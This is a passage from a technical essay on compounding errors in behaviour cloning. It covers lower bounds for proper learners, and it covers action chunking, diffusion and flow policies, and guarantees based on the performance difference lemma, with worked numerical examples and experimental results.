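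The exponent comes from the number of steps over which the proof can show growth. The proof compares two runs of the same policy that start slightly apart, and shows that their mean distance grows at every step even if one ignores the part of the distribution beyond some limit. Anti-concentration guarantees that this part does not account for all the growth. The limit has to rise at each step by a factor that depends on $\alpha$ and $p$, and the argument stops working when the limit is too large for the policy to count as nearly linear. The number of steps before that happens is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon_n)$, so the total growth is a power of $1/\varepsilon_n$.

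The constant $C'$ in the proof is at least 100, so the power $\eta$ is at most 0.01. With $\varepsilon_n$ at one in a million, $\varepsilon_n^{1-\eta}$ exceeds $\varepsilon_n$ by at most 15 per cent. The coin does much worse. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to rare large errors than a mean does, which halves the exponent derived above to about 0.44 for the challenging pair, against at least 0.99 in the lower bound. Simchowitz and colleagues call the theorem "qualitatively unimprovable" for this construction, which is fair, since the coin does lose some of the exponent. The best exponent that a cleverer use of noise could achieve is still unknown, and could lie almost anywhere between 0.44 and 0.99.

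### When no policy escapes

All the policies so far depend on the learner having little to guess. There are only two possible reactions, and the right one stays the same for the whole run. If the sign $\xi$ could change from step to step, an adversary could make the alternating policy and the rings wrong every time. A memory would be useless too, because the last sign wouldn't help predict the next. The coin would do as well as before, since it is right half the time whatever the sign.

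Theorem 4 describes a family in which the coin fails as well. The systems may now be unstable on their own, though each expert still keeps its own system perfectly stable. In its basic form, the family moves by

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,O_t x_t+u_t$$

after the opening step. The state is a list of $d$ numbers, and $O_t$ is a rotation or reflection drawn at random, independently for each step. The expert knows $O_t$ and plays $-\rho\,O_tx_t$, which sends any state to zero. Since the opening action already brings the expert to zero, its recordings show nothing of the rotations.

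An imitator that is a small distance $r$ from zero is about to be thrown to a distance $\rho r$, in a direction it doesn't know. It can add an action $u$, which helps only if $u$ points the opposite way. If $\theta$ is the angle between $O_tx_t$ and $u$, then

$$\|x_{t+1}\|^2=\rho^2r^2+\|u\|^2+2\rho r\|u\|\cos\theta\ \ge\ \rho^2r^2\sin^2\theta .$$

The inequality holds with equality only if the imitator chooses the best length for $u$. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost certainly close to perpendicular. With $d=100$, for example, $\cos\theta$ typically has magnitude about 0.1, so even an action of ideal length leaves more than 99 per cent of $\rho r$. Randomizing the policy doesn't help, because a random guess is as close to perpendicular as a deliberate one. Remembering the whole run doesn't help either, because the past contains no information about the next rotation.

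The proof asks only for growth by $\sqrt\rho$ per step and bounds the probability that a given step falls short of it by $e^{-d(1-1/\rho)^2/2}$. Adding up these probabilities shows that the error grows throughout the run with probability at least one half, provided that

$$H\le\tfrac12\,e^{\,d(1-1/\rho)^2/2}.$$

With $\rho=4$ the error at least doubles at every step. Ten dimensions are enough for a run of 8 steps, 20 are enough for a run of 138, and every two or three further dimensions double the length of the run. Dimensions of this size are ordinary in robotics, where an arm with seven joints has 14 positions and velocities.

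When the system and expert do not depend on time, Simchowitz and colleagues use position in the state space to track time. They place exponentially many small balls in the space, each with its own rotation, and the expert moves from the centre of one ball to the centre of the next. By Theorem 4, some proper algorithm has an expert-distribution error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on every problem in the family. But every algorithm, whatever policies it returns, has an execution error of at least a constant times $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n,1\}$ on at least one of these problems.

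A better proof probably couldn't remove the limit on $H$ entirely. In one dimension a rotation is only a choice of sign, and the policies above stop the errors growing. In $d$ dimensions a policy could try directions one after another until one is close enough to work, but the number of directions it has to try grows exponentially with $d$. This search would succeed on a long enough run, which is why Simchowitz and colleagues think the number of dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

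In this family, the imitator meets a new, unrelated and unknown rotation at every point on its path. If the same unknown rotation $O$ applied everywhere, each step would reveal how $O$ acts in one direction, because $x_{t+1}-u_t=\rho\,Ox_t$. After at most $d$ steps, the current state would be a combination of earlier ones, and a policy with memory could cancel the error completely. The error might grow considerably before then, but the growth would not depend on the horizon. Theorem 4 therefore rules out a general method for unstable systems, but memory may still help in particular ones.

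### What the policies have to know

Switching between reactions helps stop the errors growing, because the policy does not use a wrong reaction for long. To do this, the policy must already have a short list of reactions that includes the right one. Averaging the two experts' reactions and adding the same noise everywhere are also improper, but neither stops the growth.

The clock, the rings and the coin all need a fairly accurate estimate of $\rho$. Suppose the true factor is $r$ and the alternating policy is designed for 1.5. Over two steps it multiplies the error by $r^2-2.25$ for either sign of $\xi$, so the error dies out only if $r$ is between about 1.12 and 1.80. At $r=2$ the error grows by about a third per step. The policy with a memory avoids this problem but depends on accurate measurements. It divides by the initial error of 0.01, so misreading the next state by 0.01 shifts its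 estimate of $\xi\rho$ by 1, which is enough to stop the correction from working.

In the theorem's families, the damaging error occurs once, in the first action. A robot is likely to make a new error at every step, which would affect the coin-toss policy most. If each step adds 0.01 to the state, the alternating policy still keeps the scalar system within 0.04 of zero. Under the coin-toss policy, four or five wrong tosses in a row push the error past 1. Such a streak happens on average once every 30 to 60 steps, so a run of several hundred steps would almost certainly include a large error.

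Nothing in ordinary training would favor any of these policies over a proper one, since they fit the recordings no better. In Proposition H.1, the learner can use them because the whole problem family, including both candidate systems, is known in advance and a human has written the switching rule into the algorithm.

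## Action chunking and diffusion policies: theory and experiments

Robot engineers already use two kinds of improper policy, action chunking and diffusion policies. A theorem guarantees that with chunking, errors do not compound in stable systems if the chunks are long enough. Experiments also support chunking, since the same network can do better just by executing more actions before the next observation. The case for diffusion policies is weaker. They beat ordinary regression on some tasks, but they do almost as well without their randomness, so the coin-tossing mechanism from the last section probably does not explain their success.

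### How each method leaves the class

Suppose that the expert is smooth, deterministic and Markovian, as in the families of Simchowitz and colleagues. A chunking policy chooses $\ell$ actions at once from the state at the start of the chunk, so the third action depends on the state two steps earlier and on the action's position in the chunk. The policy may therefore act differently in the same state depending on whether that state falls at the start or in the middle of a chunk, which a Markovian policy cannot do. The chunking policy can still match the expert exactly on the expert's path if it correctly predicts the states the expert will reach.

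The number of actions the robot executes matters here, not the number the network predicts. If a network predicts sixteen actions but the robot executes only the first before looking again, the policy is still Markovian.

A diffusion policy turns random numbers $z$ into an action $F(z,x)$ in several steps, using a neural network that takes the state $x$ as input at each step. For a deterministic expert, the correct $F$ would ignore $z$. A trained $F$ never quite does, and the remaining spread in its actions generally varies with the state. This makes the policy non-simple, even if the expert has only one strategy.

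A user can also set $z$ to zero every time, which makes the policy a deterministic function of the state. If the robot also executes one action at a time and the network is smooth, the policy is simple, and the lower bound on simple policies applies again. The same is true of flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies and which most of the experiments below use.

### Why chunking stops the errors growing

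Imitator B, which drove off the dished road, shows how chunking works. Ignoring its one-centimetre bias, it steers by $u=0.2x$. This rule multiplies the distance from the centre by 1.1 per step on the original road, where $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, and by 0.7 on the more deeply dished road.

Now let B plan in chunks, using the deeper road as its model. From a distance $x_0$ it predicts the distances $x_0,\ 0.7x_0,\ 0.49x_0$ and so on, and steers by 0.2 times each prediction. The model is wrong, but after $\ell$ steps on the actual road the car is at

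$$\big(2\cdot0.9^{\ell}-0.7^{\ell}\big)\,x_0 .$$

| Actions per chunk | Factor per chunk | An error of 1 cm after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 97 cm |
| 2 | 1.13 | 19 cm |
| 4 | 1.07 | 2.3 cm |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.64 cm |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.27 cm |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.05 cm |

B still steers in the wrong direction, but within a chunk it responds to a predicted distance, which shrinks, rather than the actual distance, which its steering has increased. Its mistakes therefore can't affect its later actions until its next observation, and meanwhile the slope of the road brings the car back. With six or more actions per chunk, the effect of the slope outweighs that of B's steering.

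In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general version of this. They make three assumptions:

- The true system has exponential incremental stability without any control, with constants $C$ and $\rho$.
- The policies are $L$-Lipschitz.
- The learned policy comes with a model of the dynamics, and the policy and model together are exponentially stable with the same constants.

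The main step is to compare two runs that begin a chunk a distance $\delta$ apart. After $i$ steps, their predicted states differ by at most $C\rho^i\delta$, so their planned actions differ by at most $LC\rho^i\delta$. By the end of the chunk, the true system has damped the effect of that difference to at most $LC^2\rho^{\ell-1}\delta$. There are $\ell$ such contributions, plus what remains of the initial distance, so the runs end the chunk at most

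$$\big(C\rho^{\ell}+\ell\,L\,C^2\rho^{\ell-1}\big)\,\delta$$

apart. The factor $\ell$ grows slowly and $\rho^\ell$ shrinks exponentially, so for long enough chunks the distance shrinks. For B, with $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=0.2$, this bound guarantees shrinkage from 13 actions per chunk, about twice as many as B needs.

Zhang and colleagues require a chunk length of

$$\ell\ >\ \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L,C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

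where poly stands for some polynomial. The true system is then exponentially stable under the chunked policy, with $\sqrt\rho$ in place of $\rho$. Since $L$ and $C$ appear only inside a logarithm, even quite sensitive policies need only moderately long chunks.

Once the system is stable with the imitator in the loop, the errors can't compound. Theorem 1 in the paper expresses this in squared errors:

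$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\big\{1,\ \|\hat x_t-x_t^*\|^2+\|\hat u_t-u_t^*\|^2\big\}\ \le\ K\cdot\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|\tilde u_t-u_t^*\|^2 .$$

The sum on the left measures how far apart the imitator's and the expert's states and actions are when each runs from the same starting state. On the right, $\tilde u_t$ is the action the chunked policy would plan along the expert's run. The constant $K$ depends on $L$, $C$ and $\rho$, but not on the horizon. If the right-hand side falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings, so does the left.

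The model does not have to resemble the true dynamics. This makes the theorem relevant to proper learners, because every policy in the class of Simchowitz and colleagues is stable under the dynamics paired with it. A proper learner can therefore pick the wrong expert together with the wrong dynamics and still satisfy the third assumption. Executing the chosen policy in chunks makes it improper and can prevent it from failing.

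In the challenging pair with $\mu=\tfrac14$, applying the second expert's rule to system 1 with feedback at every step multiplies the sideways error by 2.19 per step. If the rule is instead used to plan a chunk of actions with system 2 as the model, the plan contains only one correction, because one is enough to remove the error in system 2. In system 1, the error grows to about 3.1 times its starting size and then decays, because system 1 is stable without correction. The error falls below its starting size after 24 steps, so the rule no longer causes exponential growth when chunks are at least that long. The planned actions also fit the recordings perfectly, because the two systems look identical on the expert's path.

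A robot that is unstable on its own can still meet the first assumption. Many robot arms take position commands for the hand, and a fast low-level controller then moves the joints to that position. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arm and controller together, which the policy commands, have the required stability. The third assumption is harder to check, since most engineers train a network to output $\ell$ actions directly, without an explicit model, and nothing in that training ensures that a stable model exists.

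### Chunking with and without retraining

Zhang and colleagues first tested chunking on a six-dimensional version of the hard construction, with $\mu=\tfrac18$. They generated 100 expert runs of 64 steps each and trained networks to predict chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions. The networks had the same design except for output size, and none explicitly modeled the dynamics. All reached a training error of at most $10^{-6}$. When the policy received a new observation at every step, its errors still grew exponentially, and chunking reduced that growth.

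This experiment nearly isolates the effect of chunking. But a network trained to predict sixteen actions solves a different training problem from one trained to predict a single action, and it could learn a better internal representation of the task.

Their robot experiment separates the two effects. It uses tool_hang, a simulated task from the robomimic suite in which an arm must insert a hook precisely and hang a tool on it. The expert was a trained network that saw the full state and acted deterministically. They trained imitators on 100 successful expert runs to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions. They then ran each imitator several times, changing only how many of its predicted actions the arm executed before the next observation. They trained three networks for each setting and tested each on 50 runs.

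Success rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks, but fell again when the chunks were long. The paper shows the success rates only as curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine. Predicting further ahead helped somewhat, but less than executing more of the predicted actions.

The imitators couldn't have benefited from representing several strategies, because the expert had only one, or from inferring hidden information, because they saw the full state. Better representations can't explain the differences between runs of the same network either. The network is Markovian with one action per observation and non-Markovian with several, so the experiment isolates this kind of improperness.

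It does not show that stability is the reason for the gain. On Libero-90, policies that compute every action from an older state, without fixing a sequence of actions in advance, do about as well as chunked ones. This suggests that using older information may be enough to get the benefit.

### A benchmark that random noise wins

Simchowitz and colleagues ran a larger comparison on their hard construction in four dimensions, again with $\mu=\tfrac18$. They generated 8,192 expert runs from system 1, with a small random network as the function $g$ that determines the opening action. They trained an ordinary regression network, a diffusion policy that executed one action at a time, and diffusion policies that executed chunks. They ran each policy for up to 32 steps from 16 starting states and repeated the training with five random seeds.

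A run's error was its largest sideways deviation, in the direction where the expert stays at zero. Regression did badly, and its error grew quickly with the length of the run. The diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further. The error of the chunked policies did not grow exponentially.

As training of the regression network went on, its error on held-back recordings fell while its cost when run rose. The challenging pair suggests a reason. Suppose that a network copies a fraction $c$ of the expert's action on the line and does not react to sideways errors at all. In system 1, the larger eigenvalue is then

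$$1-\tfrac12\mu+\tfrac32\mu\sqrt c .$$

The eigenvalue exceeds 1 when $c$ exceeds one ninth, so an untrained network that outputs nearly zero is safe, but one that has learned to copy the expert is not. For $\mu=\tfrac18$ and perfect copying, the eigenvalue is 1.125, and an error present at the first step grows about 39-fold by the thirty-second. This happens even if the network never reacts in the wrong direction and only copies what it has seen while ignoring what it hasn't.

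Random noise beat every learned policy, which is the most awkward result. Simchowitz and colleagues drew each component of the action independently from a normal distribution with variance $\tfrac16$, regardless of the state. The noise gave larger errors than the learned policies early in the run, but these errors did not accumulate, because the system is stable on its own. Errors also did not accumulate when they applied no action.

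Noise controls this system poorly. In the linear pair with $\mu=\tfrac18$, it makes the sideways position vary with a standard deviation of about 4, while the expert keeps it at zero. The noise also fails to imitate the expert. In four dimensions, its root-mean-square distance from the expert's action is at least 0.82 at every step, so the expert-distribution error over 32 steps is at least 26.

The result is consistent with the theorem. The noise has the same distribution in every state, so the policy is simple and the lower bound applies to it. But the bound grows only up to a ceiling, and a policy that makes a constant error from the start can stay near that ceiling however long the run is.

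The benchmark therefore tests whether a policy destabilises the system, and a policy can pass even if it ignores the expert. The benchmark is useful for finding compounding errors in policies that already fit the recordings well, but much less useful for ranking imitators unless one also reports how well each fits. A policy can't pass robot tasks such as tool_hang this way, because it scores nothing if it never approaches the hook.

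The comparison between regression and diffusion has other limits. The two networks had different architectures, and Simchowitz and colleagues trained them with different batch sizes and learning rates, so the diffusion policy's state-dependent noise was only one of several differences. The comparison among diffusion policies with different chunk lengths is cleaner. Also, all the runs came from system 1, so the experiment shows which reaction ordinary training happens to produce there, while the theorem is about the worse of two systems.

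### Why diffusion policies work

The usual explanation for the success of diffusion policies is that they can represent several strategies. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network trained with squared error learns the average and drives into the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can learn both routes.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this explanation and several others on 28 benchmarks. Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs used the same architectures for flow and regression policies. On most tasks the two did about equally well. Flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a few tasks, mainly those needing high precision, such as inserting a part. Architecture and chunk length mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

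If flow policies work well because they can represent several strategies, averaging their possible actions should ruin their performance. Pan and colleagues tested this by running the same policies with random starting noise, with the noise set to zero, and with the actions averaged over 64 random draws.

| How the policy ran | Success on Tool-Hang | Success on Kitchen | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
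| Random noise | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| Zero noise | 78% | 99% | 97% |
| Average action | 76% | 97% | 95% |

The success rates hardly change. Pan and colleagues also sampled many actions in ambiguous states, such as those where a block could be pushed from either side, and found one cluster of actions instead of two. They suggest that demonstrations are too sparse for conflicting actions to occur in nearly the same state, so the network can learn to switch quickly from one action to the other.

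The zero-noise row is the most informative for the question of proper and improper learning. Removing the randomness lowers performance by at most two percentage points, so these policies can't be relying much on state-dependent noise. A mechanism like the benevolent gambler's ruin may explain how some diffusion policy could escape the lower bound, but it does not explain why these policies succeed.

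Pan and colleagues also trained both kinds of policy on new demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Trained on the original human data, the flow policies had succeeded in 78 per cent of runs and the regression policies in 58 per cent. With the deterministic data, the figures were 72 and 64 per cent. They conclude that multiple strategies do not fully explain the difference. That seems right, but the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so hidden variety in the human data may account for a good part of it.

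This experiment doesn't isolate improperness either, because the deterministic expert was a flow policy with its noise set to zero. A flow policy run in the same way could have reproduced it exactly, so the flow learner was arguably closer to being proper for this expert than the regression learner.

### Expressive networks and repeated computation

A flow policy computes its action in several passes through the network, nine in most of these experiments. One might expect this to let it represent more complicated rules than a single pass can. For distributions of actions with a single peak, Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this. If the network's output at each pass changes at most $\Lambda$ times as fast as the state, then even with infinitely many passes the final action changes at most

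$$\Lambda\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}$$

times as fast, where $\kappa$ measures how concentrated the distribution is. For a nearly deterministic expert $\kappa$ is very large, so the extra passes add almost nothing to the steepness that the policy can reach.

Their measurements agree. On Tool-Hang with full-state observations, the regression policies were slightly more sensitive to changes in the state than the flow policies, with average estimated slopes of 1.71 and 1.41. In a separate test, they trained small networks on $\sin(1/x)$, which oscillates faster and faster near zero. Neither regression nor flow captured the fast oscillations. The policy with rings around zero also has to change sign ever more often near zero, so ordinary training would be unlikely to find such a policy even if the training objective favored it.

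Pan and colleagues built simplified versions of a flow policy to find out which part is responsible for its performance. One of them, the *minimal iterative policy*, makes only two passes. The first predicts an action from the state, and the second takes the state and 0.9 times that prediction and produces the final action. During training, the second pass receives 0.9 times the expert's action plus a little random noise, and learns to recover the expert's action. No noise is added when the robot runs.

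This policy did about as well as flow policies with nine passes. On LIBERO-10, one of the harder groups of tasks in the LIBERO suite, it succeeded in 82.2 per cent of runs, compared with 81.6 per cent for flow and 78.0 per cent for regression with squared error. When Pan and colleagues kept the noise in training but used only one pass, the policy did about as well as regression, and with two passes but no noise it did worse.

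They interpret the training noise as preparing the network for the second pass. The first guess is never exactly right when the robot runs, and a network trained only on perfect guesses would not have learned how to handle a slightly wrong one. This is the compounding-error problem occurring within the computation of a single action.

The minimal iterative policy is a deterministic function of the observed state. It may be improper relative to single-pass networks, since two passes can compute functions that one pass of the same network cannot. But if it executed one action at a time and its network were smooth, it would be simple, and it would fail on some problem in the hard family. The comparison with regression policies does not measure the benefit of chunking, because both kinds of policy predict chunks of actions.

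The extra pass seems to improve behaviour off the expert's path. Pan and colleagues found that regression, flow and the minimal iterative policy had about the same error on held-out recordings, even where their success rates differed. They also moved the robot slightly away from the recorded states and measured how far each predicted action lay from the space spanned by the expert's actions in nearby states. Flow and the minimal iterative policy stayed closer to that space than regression did.

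This fits the theory in one respect, since policies that do equally well on the expert's states can still differ elsewhere. But Pan and colleagues call it a mystery why repeated computation should favour better behaviour there. Simchowitz and Pfrommer also co-wrote this study, so its criticism of the usual explanation does not come from opponents of their theory.

### The noise of the optimiser

An older explanation for failures in imitation is the training algorithm, rather than the kind of policy. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate a simulated two-legged walker. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each, deterministic dynamics and expert, and a class of networks that included the expert's own.

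The error on held-back recordings fell smoothly during training, but the reward from running the policy fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive updates of the network. Training algorithms estimate each update from a small random batch of data, which adds a little noise to the network's weights. Block and colleagues found that the walker's feedback loop amplified this noise into large differences in performance. Larger networks did not help, nor did standard regularisation or an unlimited supply of fresh expert runs.

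Averaging the weights over recent updates did help, and it took almost no extra computation. This remedy is proper if the class consists of all networks with a given architecture, because averaging the weights of such networks gives another network in the class, whereas averaging their outputs generally does not. So one can sometimes make a cloned policy much more reliable without leaving the class. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees failure only on some problem in their family, and the walker is a different problem.

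It also complicates comparisons between methods. If one group averages the weights of its diffusion policy and another reports a single checkpoint of a regression policy, the difference in their scores may have little to do with diffusion.

### What a robot loses by not looking

A chunked policy cannot respond to anything that happens during a chunk. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a target can become outdated even while the robot is still sensing and computing. It adds that a robot that acts while computing its next decision also needs a rule for when new observations should replace the old plan.

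The dished road shows how much chunking can worsen control. Suppose that the imitator has learned the expert's rule perfectly, and that a gust of wind pushes the car a metre sideways just after an observation. If the imitator observes the car's position at every step, the car is within a centimetre of the centre seven steps later. If it executes chunks of eight actions, only the slope of the road moves the car back toward the centre before the next observation, when the car is still 48 centimetres off. Under a steady crosswind that adds a centimetre per step, the car settles two centimetres from the centre with observations at every step, but reaches 5.7 centimetres from it in every chunk with chunking.

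Imitator B needs chunks of at least six actions to stay on the road, so this drawback is worth accepting. An accurate imitator that is already stable gains nothing from chunking. The logarithm in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues means that chunks need not be very long, and chunks longer than necessary add little stability.

The experiments measure part of the harm from acting without new observations. On tool_hang, success fell once the robot arm executed long chunks. The longest chunk had 32 actions, so at 20 actions per second the arm went about a second and a half without a new observation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, chunking severely reduced performance. HalfCheetah has no low-level controller to stabilise it, so the theorem's first assumption fails. In a system that multiplies errors by 1.5 at every step, a disturbance just after an observation would be about 17 times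 as large seven steps later.

Neither experiment pushes the robot or moves an object during a chunk, so neither directly measures how much slower a chunked policy reacts to outside disturbances. How much this delay matters probably depends on what has changed. If someone bumps a robot arm, its low-level controller can return the hand to the commanded position before the chunk ends, but if someone moves the cup the arm is reaching for, the controller will still take the hand to the cup's old position.

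## When a proper learner is enough at deployment

In the hard families, proper learners fail because the recordings don't show how to correct a sideways error. If the learner can get this information some other way, or doesn't need it, a policy that fits the expert well on the expert's states also performs well at deployment, and it can stay smooth, Markovian and inside the class. This holds when the imitator keeps the true system stable, when it can match the expert's actions exactly (as with words or chess moves), or when the recordings include states slightly off the expert's path.

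### Replacing the expert one step at a time

The basic tool is an identity known as the *performance difference lemma*. Let $Q_h(x,u)$ be the expected cost from step $h$ onwards if the system is in state $x$, the agent plays $u$, and the imitator then acts until the end. Let $J_h$ be the average cost of a run in which the expert acts for the first $h$ steps and the imitator for the rest. Then $J_0$ is the imitator's cost and $J_H$ the expert's. The runs behind $J_{h-1}$ and $J_h$ differ only in who acts at step $h$, so

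$$J_{h-1}-J_h=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[Q_h(x_h,\hat u_h)-Q_h(x_h,\pi^*(x_h))\big].$$

Adding up these differences gives the lemma:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[Q_h(x_h,\hat u_h)-Q_h(x_h,\pi^*(x_h))\big].$$

The states in this formula are the expert's, which the recordings show. The imitator's behaviour in other states matters only through $Q_h$. If a change in the action never changes $Q_h$ by more than $L_Q$ times as much, then

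$$R_{\text{cost}}\ \le\ L_Q\,R_{\text{expert}} .$$

On the dished road, imitators A and B both have an expert-distribution error of 0.5 over fifty steps. Under A, the effect of a changed action halves at every step, so it adds up to at most twice the change. This gives $L_Q=2$ and a bound of 1, and A's actual execution error is 0.96. Under B, the effect grows by a tenth per step, which gives an $L_Q$ of about 1,060 and a bound of 530. That bound is useless because the cost is capped, so the total over fifty steps can't exceed 50.

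### Policies that keep the true system stable

A imitates safely because it keeps the actual road stable. Lemma 2.1 of Simchowitz and colleagues, whose bound appeared earlier for the challenging pair, covers all such cases. Suppose that the system with the imitator in the loop is exponentially stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and that the imitator is $L$-Lipschitz. Change one action by $\delta$. The cost of that step changes by at most $\delta$. The later states change by at most $C\delta,\ C\rho\delta,\ C\rho^2\delta$ and so on, which add up to at most $C\delta/(1-\rho)$, and the imitator's later actions change by at most $L$ times as much. Therefore

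$$L_Q\ \le\ 1+\frac{C(1+L)}{1-\rho}\ \le\ \frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}.$$

A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict its search to policies that keep them stable. If it requires stability with the constants $C$ and $\rho$, this bound applies. The expert meets this requirement, so the problem is still realisable and the learner is still proper.

However, the remaining policies may not form a convex class. In a system with state $(p,q)$ where the action becomes the next state, the rules $u=(4q,0)$ and $u=(0,4p)$ each bring every state to zero in two steps, but their average, $u=(2q,2p)$, doubles the distance from zero at every step. Proper learners may therefore no longer exactly match unrestricted ones. If the learner can measure distances on the expert's states, projection still loses at most a factor of two, which is small compared with exponential growth.

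Smooth dynamics and a smooth policy are not enough by themselves. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, study runs without a fixed end, in which a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma<1$. Suppose that the next state changes by at most $L_p$ times the combined change in state and action. The standard estimate of $L_Q$ then requires

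$$\gamma\,L_p\,(1+L)<1 .$$

Maran and colleagues call this condition very demanding. Even the safe imitator A meets it only when $\gamma$ is below 0.71, because A's corrections count in the product $L_p(1+L)$ as if they added to the error.

Without the condition, they prove a weaker bound of order $\varepsilon^\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the expert's states and $\alpha$ can be any positive number below both 1 and

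$$\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln\big(L_p(1+L)\big)} .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how fast errors grow relative to the discounting. An error of size $\varepsilon$ that grows by a factor of $L_p(1+L)$ per step reaches size 1 after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(L_p(1+L))$ steps, and by then the discount has reduced its weight to $\varepsilon^\alpha$. In general no larger exponent is possible. For imitator A with $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is only 0.03, so the guarantee hardly improves with a better fit, although A's real execution error is proportional to its bias. Guarantees like this are safe but can be far too pessimistic, because they don't account for the policy stabilising the system.

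### Discrete actions

The performance difference lemma also gives the earlier bound for discrete actions, which counts the imitator's slips. A term is zero if the imitator picks the expert's action and at most $B$, the largest possible future cost, if it does not:

$$R_{\text{cost}}\ \le\ B\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}\big[\hat u_h\ne\pi^*(x_h)\big].$$

When the loss at each step can be as high as 1, $B$ equals $H$, and the sum can also grow with $H$. Theorists therefore long expected behaviour cloning's error to grow with the square of the horizon.

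Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They count the runs that contain any disagreement, instead of adding up the disagreements. The expert and the imitator take the same path until they first disagree, so a run without a disagreement earns the same reward whoever is acting. If the reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the imitator loses at most $R$ times the probability $p$ that a run contains a disagreement. This probability is the same whether the expert or the imitator is acting.

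For a finite class of $N$ deterministic policies, the rest of the argument is short. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $p$ of runs fits all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that fits all the recordings therefore has

$$p\ \le\ \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and 99 per cent confidence, $p$ is at most 1.8 per cent, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. A learner that returns one of these policies is proper.

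The theorem of Foster and colleagues covers classes that include random policies. The learner returns the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising log loss. For a deterministic expert inside the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ here means expected reward. The proof treats each policy as a probability distribution over whole runs. Maximum likelihood brings the learned distribution close to the expert's in squared Hellinger distance, and that distance controls the probability of a disagreement.

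If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. In general, no algorithm can avoid this linear growth, even one that knows the dynamics and can query the expert during training. The proof uses an example with two states, two actions and two policies.

The size $N$ of the policy class matters because $\ln N$ can grow with the horizon $H$. It need not grow for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every step. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, $\ln N$ is proportional to $H$ and the quadratic growth returns, in which case querying the expert can help. A stochastic expert also makes the problem harder, since the error may fall only as $1/\sqrt n$.

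*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit to this result when the recordings contain mistakes. Each recorded action comes from the clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and from some noise distribution otherwise, and the goal is to perform as well as the clean expert. Learning from recordings alone can require a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 5 per cent noise, this factor is about 170 for a hundred steps and 29,000 for two hundred. This holds even if the learner knows the noise distribution, and choosing a policy outside the policy class does not help.

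A combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent reaches the final choice only after $H$ correct actions in a row, and noise always replaces the correct action with a wrong one. Then only a fraction $(1-\eta)^H$ of the recordings contains any information about the expert's final choice. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the learner can instead act itself and ask the noisy expert for advice in the states it reaches, the number of runs it needs grows at most polynomially with the horizon. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, this kind of training clearly beat learning from recordings when the expert was noisy and was competitive when the expert was clean.

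### Why exact matching fails for continuous actions

The discrete bounds require the imitator to reproduce the expert's action exactly, at least most of the time. Propositions 2.3 and B.5 of Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is impossible even for simple functions, because between two recorded points, a function with a limited slope can usually take any height in a continuous range. If an adversary draws the height at random from this range, any guess has probability zero of being exactly right, even if it is very close.

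Maran and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the imitator always adds the same tiny offset to the expert's action. Its mean squared error is tiny, but it never exactly matches the expert's action, so the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs takes its maximum value, which is 2 in the convention of Foster and colleagues. The theorem of Foster and colleagues then guarantees only that the loss is at most $8R$, although the loss can never exceed $R$ anyway.

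Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it would also introduce an error, which an unstable imitator amplifies like any other. At the challenging pair's growth rate of 2.19 per step, a rounding error of half a millimetre grows to more than a metre in ten steps.

The difficulty comes as much from the expert being deterministic as from the actions being continuous. If the expert adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to its actions, and the imitator adds the same noise around a mean that is off by $\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between their actions is about $\delta^2/4s^2$ for small $\delta$. For an offset of one centimetre, this distance is 0.0025 when $s$ is ten centimetres, but almost 2 again when $s$ is one millimetre. So the log-loss argument can still be useful for continuous actions if the expert is noisy enough.

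Continuous actions don't always lead to compounding errors in practice, either. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and on the Atari game BeamRider, which has discrete actions. They scaled the rewards to make different horizons comparable, and the imitators did no worse on longer runs in either task.

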